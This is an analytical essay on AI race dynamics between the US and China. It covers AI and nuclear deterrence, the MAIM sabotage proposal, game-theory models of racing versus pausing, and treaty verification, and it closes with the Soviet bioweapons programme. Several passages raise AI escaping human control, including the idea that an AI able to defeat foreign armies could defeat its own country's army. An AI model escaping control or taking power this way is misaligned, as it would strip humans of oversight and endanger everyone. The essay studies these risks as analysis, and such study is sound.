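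If AI research sped up tenfold in both countries, the leader's AI would get much further ahead, but the leader would have no more time to use that advantage. Suppose an American laboratory starts a recursion four months before a Chinese one. By the time the Chinese laboratory starts its own, the American one has made 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. But if the Chinese recursion runs at the same speed, it reaches each level four months after the American one. China's shortage of chips would probably lengthen that delay, because thousands of AI researchers need a lot of computing power.

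Hendrycks and colleagues divide the weapons that might result into two classes. Weapons in the first class, such as much better drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked a rival's power and water systems all at once, would give a country "subnuclear dominance". That country could win a conventional war but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Weapons in the second class would remove that fear, and only they would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. The paper calls this advantage a "strategic monopoly" and compares it to the conquistadors' position against the Aztecs.

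### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still fire back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani pointed out that states have always struggled to impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals, because they fear retaliation.

To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy almost all of its opponent's missiles at once. If a country has 300 missiles, each on its own launcher, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one before it fires, three missiles survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 5 per cent. If the attacker can also shoot down 90 per cent of the survivors, there is still about a one-in-four chance that at least one gets through. In practice, failures would tend to happen together, since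 a single submarine that the attacker lost track of would carry many missiles.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a detailed case that AI could overcome these odds. Pimpale argues that high costs have protected nuclear forces more than physics has, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

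Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake, and the United States plans to launch the first of a new group of these satellites in 2028. Laser satellites could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods show only where a submarine is at that moment, so Pimpale would add underwater drones to follow each one, though drones can't yet do this well on their own. The submarines could respond by slowing down or diving deeper, and their navy could hunt the drones. The attacker would have to track every submarine continuously and then sink them all within minutes.

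China and Russia also have mobile launchers, which disperse on land in a crisis. The same radar satellites could look for these. An attacker that knows a launcher's exact position can destroy it, but only if the launcher is still there when the weapon arrives. According to Pimpale, a submarine-launched missile on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move almost seven kilometres in that time.

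The Iran war suggests that it is hard to destroy an enemy's last few launchers. Even with Maven and against weak air defences, American forces had not stopped Iran's attacks by November. Missile attacks fell by 90 per cent early in the war, which is a great success against conventional missiles, but if the missiles were nuclear, the remaining 10 per cent could still destroy several cities.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived, and its problem has always been cost. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side buying interceptors runs out of money first. Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the interceptor's price tenfold, which would only make it as cheap as a missile. Interceptors would become the better buy if AI brought their price down to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction.

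Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that the price of parts includes a lot of design and testing. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This argument is plausible for specialised parts, but much less so for fuel and metal.

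An attacker knows where missile silos are, but the missiles' owner can fire them as soon as it detects an attack. The attacker would therefore have to blind or slow down the warning system. Pimpale thinks models like Mythos could find flaws that help confuse such a system, but doubts that anyone could hack one outright. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), points out that countries can disconnect their nuclear command networks from all others. Delaney expects that even an attack by tiny drones that jammed the launch mechanisms could leave dozens of warheads able to fire. Some countries also plan for losing their command networks altogether. British submarine captains, for example, carry sealed orders for use if their government no longer exists.

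Even if AI finished the designs overnight, the leader would need years to manufacture thousands of satellites, drones and interceptors. The rival would see many of them going into orbit and could use the time to build more missiles, improve its own AI or steal the leader's. A four-month lead would be far too short, but several years might be enough, particularly if robots did much of the manufacturing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons offer only temporary protection, because a nuclear state without comparable AI would eventually be unable to improve its deterrent quickly enough. That seems right if the leader can keep its lead for long enough.

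A decisive advantage over a nuclear power is therefore possible in principle but very unlikely to come from a lead as short as the present one. But people can fear such an advantage even if it isn't real. The think tank RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear war in 2017 and concluded that "even if AI only modestly improves" a country's ability to track enemy missiles, it might substantially undermine the enemy's sense of security (Government Executive, 2018). A government that feared for its missiles might keep them ready to fire at the first sign of an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

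### Why racing for a decisive lead could backfire

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a small gap in AI may not be decisive, and in *Against racing to AGI* they give further reasons to doubt that one country could get far enough ahead. A rival can steal the leader's model, and the authors don't expect AI companies to be able to stop a determined state from doing so any time soon. The fast recursion that could open up a large gap also makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI, in which case no country has the advantage. The authors accept that these reasons aren't conclusive, because AI could help companies protect their models and a series of better training methods could quickly produce a large lead.

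In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. Racing makes sense only if this is true, and if governments understand it and care above all about survival. But a Chinese government that shared this belief would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could copy the work and keep up if its spies could get into the project, and might attack if they couldn't.

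Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not sabotage a US project, and see problems with all of them. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large uses too much power and equipment and employs too many people to stay secret. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

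The same assumptions make success dangerous too. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of its own country if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their own country's courts and legislature as over foreign armies, so the United States could lose its democracy by winning a race meant to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that officials afraid of losing to China might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere during the Manhattan Project at three in a million.

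The trap argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage, because a rival would then be less desperate. It also doesn't always make stopping the right choice. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America holds back. If that government thinks Chinese superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control, it will race. They answer that the 20 per cent isn't fixed. A Chinese government with the same fears would also prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the Americans were doing so, which makes the situation a stag hunt.

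### How the threat of sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same fear but doubt that any treaty would hold without a threat of force behind it. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Under MAIM, a country that made a bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project. They believe this already describes the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are so easy to attack. Their attacks become more serious step by step:

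| Step | Example | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's messages through a flaw in its chat software | Nothing, if it works |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, or making chips fail more often | Poor results, which look like ordinary bugs |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply | Obvious damage, perhaps without proof of who did it |
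| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres or power stations | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI | A general crisis |

The first two columns follow the paper. Its authors think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage.

A country could try to protect its project by burying the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Saboteurs could also reach the site during construction.

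The threat of sabotage can deter a country only if its rival can detect a dangerous project in time and damage it badly. The country must also believe that the attack would come, and expect to lose more by continuing the project than by stopping. Both sides must understand that an attack on a data centre is not the start of a general war.

Some of the paper's proposals would make these conditions more likely. The two governments would tell each other in advance what would provoke which response, and would build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, following the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Later, AI inspectors might examine a rival's code and report only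 whether it broke the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to last only until the two sides can verify a better arrangement.

### The case against MAIM, and the reply

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections is that a country would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. For example, if success is worth 100 to the leader, the project costs 10 and sabotage only destroys the project, trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of sabotage is below 90 per cent. If sabotage also leads to a conflict in which the leader loses another 50, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. MAIM therefore deters much better if rivals threaten more than the project itself, but that also makes a war more likely.

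Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They say MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a project. The leader would have to spend money and time on protection, and might choose a less dangerous line of research. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it is much weaker than the original claim that no power would dare to try for a monopoly.

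RAND also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 data centre sites in China alone, but an attacker wouldn't need to hit them all. Developers train the most capable models in a few very large data centres, and damage to the power supply of those centres could delay training by months. Mazarr's objection will become stronger if developers learn to train such models across many scattered sites.

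The most serious problem is knowing when to attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold describes two opposite mistakes. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a real bid because the crucial advance was in a training method, which satellites can't photograph. DeepSeek's R1 was a harmless example of the second mistake, since senior American officials said it had surprised them. Closer spying would help, but spies who watch a project can also steal from it, so the country being watched has a good reason to shut them out.

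A government afraid of the second mistake has an incentive to attack early. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first. The RAND authors, quoted by Mazarr, call the result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under MAIM, a government that waits too long could lose for good, whereas under MAD each side could wait out a possible false alarm because it could still retaliate if the alarm turned out to be real.

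Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a Chinese government that misread an American data centre would be alarmed with or without MAIM. But it would find it harder to do nothing if it had prepared attacks and publicly said it would use them.

The critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI takes over research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose tolerating AI-assisted research and drawing the line at fully automated AI research, but a government would have to decide how much human involvement separates the two. Delaney adds that the leading country could deliberately move in steps too small to provoke a response.

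Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the worry that a recursion could be over within days or weeks, because most projections say it would take months to years. The comparison with cyberattacks supports their argument less than they think. Such an attack is a single hostile act that a country can avoid without giving anything up, but automated research would grow out of the ordinary work of AI companies, which would have to give up a great deal to stay well clear of the line.

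Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM also lacks the reliable retaliation and the certainty about who attacked that make MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this misunderstands the proposal. They say MAIM works by pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so the attacker's identity doesn't matter. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives the attacker cover. But that cover weakens the deterrent, because if the engineers blame a bug, they fix it and carry on, and their government never learns that it has crossed a line.

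Iran is also a poor guide to what would happen between nuclear powers, since it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even against Iran, pre-emption did not produce a stable standoff, and five months after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, the United States and Israel were at war with it. A better precedent may be the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

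Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM could easily fail even if each step is more likely than not. Delaney also thinks milder attacks are much more likely than missile strikes, since states already hack each other regularly.

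Even a successful standoff might not last. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better chips and training methods will eventually allow a smaller data centre to do what only the largest can do now, so saboteurs would have more sites to search. AI could also make large projects so secure that cyberattacks stop working, and a rival would then have to either launch missiles or let the project continue.

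RAND researchers have since proposed the opposite approach. Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other's progress, and disperse and protect their data centres. He bases this on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives through thousands of small advances, unevenly across fields, and no single moment gives anyone total dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI infrastructure that could survive an attack.

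If that forecast is right, protecting data centres is sensible and MAIM is needlessly dangerous. If a recursion can produce a decisive lead within months, protection mostly benefits whoever is ahead and makes the other side more desperate. Weapons are hard to build quickly, which favours Mazarr's view for now. But both governments would have to share that view, and neither can be sure the other does.

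### Promising not to use the lead

If fear of subjugation could drive a rival to attack, the leader might try to remove that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is hopeless, and say that American assurances would not comfort Russia. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest take the possibility more seriously. They look for ways the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it became able to.

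Such a promise has two problems that ordinary promises don't. The first, which the authors call the power shift problem, is that the United States would make the promise while other countries could still punish it for breaking the promise, but would have to keep it after they no longer could. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge might change, or the same people might change their minds once total dominance was within reach.

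Governments usually show that they are sincere by accepting some loss. Spending money up front wouldn't show that America is peaceful, because an aggressive America would spend it too. It might even spend more, since it has more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate. Staking its reputation on a public promise works slightly better, because breaking the promise would do the government some harm. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its word only if that harm is at least as great as its gain from domination. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country that dominated the world could ignore what others thought of it.

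Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But a deposit that looks enormous today might look trivial to a country that superintelligence had made vastly richer, and an American government powerful enough to defeat China might take the chips back.

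The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible. American companies could train their models to refuse to help with it, or the armed forces could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and a model that did refuse might still help build a successor that didn't. The weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and nobody could trigger them by faking an attack. In both cases the rival would also need proof that the United States was not hiding other models or weapons, and to get it the rival might have to track most of the computing power in the country.

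More modest measures are available now. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, or the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons that AI had helped design. Patell and Guest think no single step would be enough, but several together might be, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that the worst will happen. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If American measures halve the last figure, the risk falls to 5 per cent, which could be enough to make a preventive war seem the worse risk.

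American leaders have mostly sent the opposite signal. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", and Trump has been just as open about wanting to win. China would also have to believe that a promise of restraint would outlast the president who made it, but some American rules on chip exports have lasted only a few months.

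## A game-theory model of when rival states race or pause

Reassurance helps only if the other government would rather see both sides stop than try to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to find out when a self-interested state would prefer that both stop. Most of them are philosophers at the Belgian university KU Leuven. Two also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, so those two have a stake in the answer.

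### How the model works

In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence. One may have a lead in computing power, research and wealth, called the capability gap. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes every precaution and has no risk of losing control of its own AI.

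"Pause" is a slightly misleading word, because two states that pause agree to proceed carefully rather than stop, and one of them eventually wins the contest.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if W is 1 and does as well as the winner if W is 0. A catastrophe leaves both states with −C. If W and C are both 1, a catastrophe is as far below losing as losing is below winning. C therefore depends on a government's values as well as on how many people would die. Leaders who thought foreign domination was hardly better than extinction would have a C close to zero.

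The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues chose a figure between median forecasts of about 5 per cent for human extinction and the 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from an older survey.

The last parameter is technological uncertainty, written σ. The paper describes it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but someone always wins in its formulas, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. If two equal states compete and only one races, the racing state wins 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

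### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What the states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe would cost so much that racing isn't worth it |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival winning outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the two are level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause if the other will, and to race if it won't |
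| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader will probably win anyway, and the laggard's best chance is to cut corners |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. The trust game is the same as Jervis's stag hunt.

Subversion requires a fairly large gap between the leader and the laggard. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Under the paper's formulas, subversion then occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Both states race if C is lower, and both pause if it is higher.

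*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely, though an experimental game is very different from a government's decision. China has less computing power than the US, but so far its government has seemed less interested in superintelligence than American companies are. Subversion is therefore better treated as something China might do if it became desperate than as its current behaviour.

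### The older model

Roussel and colleagues built on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, any number of teams compete, and each can choose any level of safety from none to total. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. That team's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended.

In the older model, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when two teams are bitter enemies, each knows how capable the other is, and skipping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. The chance rises to 83 per cent with five such teams, and falls to 42 per cent with two teams that mind losing to each other only half as much.

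Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information increases the risk of disaster. If the two enemies know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, the chance is 50 per cent instead of 67. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

Teams in the earlier model never regard a disaster as worse than a victory by their bitterest enemy. In the newer model's terms, W is 1 and C is 0. Roussel and colleagues let C rise as high as a government's fears justify, and replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. These changes make the trust and subversion outcomes possible.

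### A worked illustration

A simplified example, which is not the paper's own calculation, shows how much depends on C. The two states are equal, W is 1, and a state that races alone always wins. If both race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the winner has an 85 per cent chance of keeping control. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 0.425 − 0.15C.

| What a state gets | Formula | C = 1 | C = 5 |
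|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| It pauses alone | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.75 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.70 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 0.275 by racing and −0.15 by pausing. Both states therefore race and get 0.275 each, although each would get 0.5 if both paused.

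When C is 5, racing against a pausing rival yields only 0.10, compared with 0.5 if both pause, so a state that trusts its rival will pause. If the rival races, racing too is better than pausing alone, because it yields −0.325 instead of −0.75. This is a trust game. The switch to it comes at a C of about 2.33, where racing alone yields the same 0.5 as pausing together.

A trust game can still end in a race, because a government should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. The required likelihood falls as the government's fear of catastrophe rises. It is 81 per cent at C = 3 and 52 per cent at C = 5.

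Safe harmony never occurs in this illustration, because a state that pauses alone is certain to lose and faces the same 15 per cent risk as if it had raced. In the full model, a state that pauses alone might get lucky and win safely. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give a trust game once C reaches about 1.6 and harmony once it reaches about 8.9. If σ is 0.2, those thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because haste is less likely to decide the winner.

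Other models switch between racing and pausing in the same way. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that two countries escape the prisoner's dilemma once the shared cost of racing exceeds what a country expects to gain by racing alone. In the illustration, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. A 15 per cent chance of the payoff falling from 1 to −2.33 is an expected loss of 0.5, so the two models agree on the threshold. Root (2026) also concludes, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding catastrophic risk could create conditions for cooperation.

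So racing is the better choice whatever the rival does only for governments that fear catastrophe too little compared with defeat, whereas *The Tragedy of Productivity* maintains that this is true for every government.

### What secrecy does to a freeze

In the illustration, a state that pauses while its rival races never gets a chance to respond. Suppose instead that both states have agreed to pause, but one could cheat in secret. With probability d, the other discovers the cheating early enough to resume and compete on equal terms. The cheating state's expected payoff is then 0.85 − 0.425d − 0.15C. If C = 1 and d is above about 0.47, this is less than the 0.5 it would get by keeping the agreement.

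A detection rate of 47 per cent is surprisingly low for an agreement between rivals, but it is enough because the prospect of a renewed race is a penalty. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their preferences when survival is at stake. But this penalty needs no court or sanctions, because the injured state only has to start racing again, which it would want to do anyway.

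The result depends heavily on the assumption of "on equal terms". A state that has cheated by working in secret for a year will probably still be ahead when its rival finds out. The right-hand column below assumes that a state caught cheating still wins three times out of four.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Detection needed, no head start | Detection needed, with a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | No rate is enough |
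| 1 | 47% | 94% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% |
| Above 2.33 | None | None |

At C = 1, if a state caught cheating would still win more than about 76 per cent of the time, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Inspectors therefore have to be quick as well as thorough. When C is above 2.33, neither state is tempted to cheat, but inspections would still be useful because each has to believe the other isn't racing.

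In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse this delay in more detail. They model two companies, though they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. The companies can change speed at any time, and danger arises when their AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady pace. A company that cheats builds up a lead until its rival notices. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed and the rival takes eight months to notice, the lead equals four months of work at top speed.

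The effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, no agreement to keep pace with safety research can last, however quickly cheating is detected. If the danger is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay. Between these levels, if the danger has an upper limit, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, which gives rivals a selfish reason to share that research.

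Earlier in 2026, the same two economists found a drawback to openness. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company can stop only once, permanently, and isn't sure that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. Slow detection can keep both companies racing forever, because neither gets a timely response if it stops. Somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company would like to stop second and loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Detection helps again only when it becomes faster still.

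These findings contradict the older model less than they seem to, because they concern a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues considered information about who is ahead, which frightens a leader whose rival is close. States in a freeze need to know whether anyone is still racing. Inspectors could in principle report that a laboratory is idle without revealing how good its last model was.

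### How far to trust the numbers

The model assumes that each government knows the payoffs and that both agree on the risk. If they disagree about the risk, a pause can fail even though one side wants it. A state prefers to pause only if C exceeds 2.33 when it puts the risk from racing at 15 per cent, or 9 when it puts the risk at 5 per cent. Suppose C is 5 for both states, and Washington puts the risk at 15 per cent while Beijing puts it at 5. Washington would pause if Beijing did. But Beijing would race because it would expect 0.70 from racing alone, and Washington, knowing this, would race too. Getting both governments to accept the same evidence about the risk could therefore matter as much as inspections.

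*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, calculates that if a government considers catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. That condition seems easy to meet, since the catastrophe may be human extinction, but a commenter on the post pointed out that leaders may also hope superintelligence would let them live almost forever. Their private payoffs could then be very different from their country's.

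The assumption that each state is a single actor has the same problem. An American president has to win elections and may not want to end an investment boom, while companies have shareholders who gain from racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and that more countries might join. With three equal states instead of two, each would get only a third from a joint pause, and the threshold in the illustration would rise from 2.33 to about 3.4. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be harder to keep if a third country could build superintelligence by itself.

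The assumption of a single prize has the opposite effect. Chinese models currently catch up with American ones within months, so the loser of a race might still get much of the benefit. If W were 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.67. If W were 0.3, pausing would be stable for any C above zero. But W and C probably rise together, because an AI powerful enough to give one state control over the rest would also do enormous damage if it escaped. People who think AI is an ordinary technology expect a low W, and most of them would also put the risk of catastrophe far below 15 per cent.

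The model also stops when one state wins, but in reality the loser could still build a dangerous AI of its own. The LessWrong post notes that if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing might become the best choice whatever the other side did. That holds only if the winner can't prevent the catastrophe.

A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that pausing removes all the risk. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe, however long its developers take. If pausing only halved the risk, to 7.5 per cent, the threshold in the illustration would more than double, to about 5.2. A true freeze would avoid this problem because nobody would build superintelligence while it lasted, but nobody would get the prize either, so each government would compare racing with the present balance of power. A government that valued the present at 0.7 would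 keep a freeze if C were above 1, while one that valued it at only 0.2 would need a C above 4.3. A freeze is therefore more attractive to a government that thinks delay works in its favour.

States also decide more than once. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose repeatedly until one develops AGI, and that earn money from weaker AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier if careful development is profitable and AGI still seems far off. It gets harder as AGI seems to approach, because the countries have less future income to lose. The simple model also leaves out sabotage, a third choice that could deter racing or start a war.

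The figure of 2.33 is therefore not a real-world estimate. The models are more useful for showing which changes would help avoid a race, such as a smaller prize for the winner, faster detection and greater fear of catastrophe.

### Are governments becoming more afraid?

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, so a pause may be closer to each state's self-interest than people assume. They cite a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a warning about extinction the same year, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. In polls that year, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up.

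Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and some of it no longer holds. For example, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Newer evidence from the public and the industry is stronger. In a Pew poll from February 2026, cited in the LessWrong post, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in favour of "pacing the frontier", according to Fudenberg and Koh. Neither shows that the White House is more afraid, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" suggests that he gives more weight to W than to C.

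The paper's evidence hardly covers China. Beijing signed the Bletchley Park declaration along with 27 other governments, but the paper quotes no Chinese leader. More recent speeches partly fill the gap. On 8 July 2026, Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it already was. Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, this was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically.

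These quotations may overstate China's willingness to cooperate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence and collected them to show that China is willing. In the full text of the speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and said China wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a major Chinese think tank with links to the state accepts that humans could lose control of AGI, but ranks the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. In the model, such a low estimate of the risk would keep China racing even if its leaders thought a catastrophe would be terrible.

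Xi also wants to win. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, he stressed the importance of Chinese superiority and called for new laws and risk monitoring, according to CSET's introduction to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. C is measured relative to the value of winning, so if Chinese leaders' fear of AI and desire to win both doubled, the model would predict no change in their behavior.

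## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty ban

A freeze on AI could hold despite the temptation to cheat if each state expected to catch the other quickly. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-documented case of a state cheating on a large scale without being caught. In 1972 Moscow signed a treaty banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. Other governments had no firm proof for 17 years.

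### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, after his officials concluded that the weapons had little military use. Britain had proposed a treaty that July. Its draft banned research and included a way to check compliance, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons but provides no inspectors.

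The Soviet government refused on-site inspections in arms treaties until the late 1980s, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty. The United States also seemed to risk little by signing, because it was destroying its biological weapons anyway and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, using germs found in nature. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says the Soviet Union decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a second, much larger programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Communist Party's leaders, argued that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Some of his colleagues thought he mainly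 wanted money and influence for Soviet biology.

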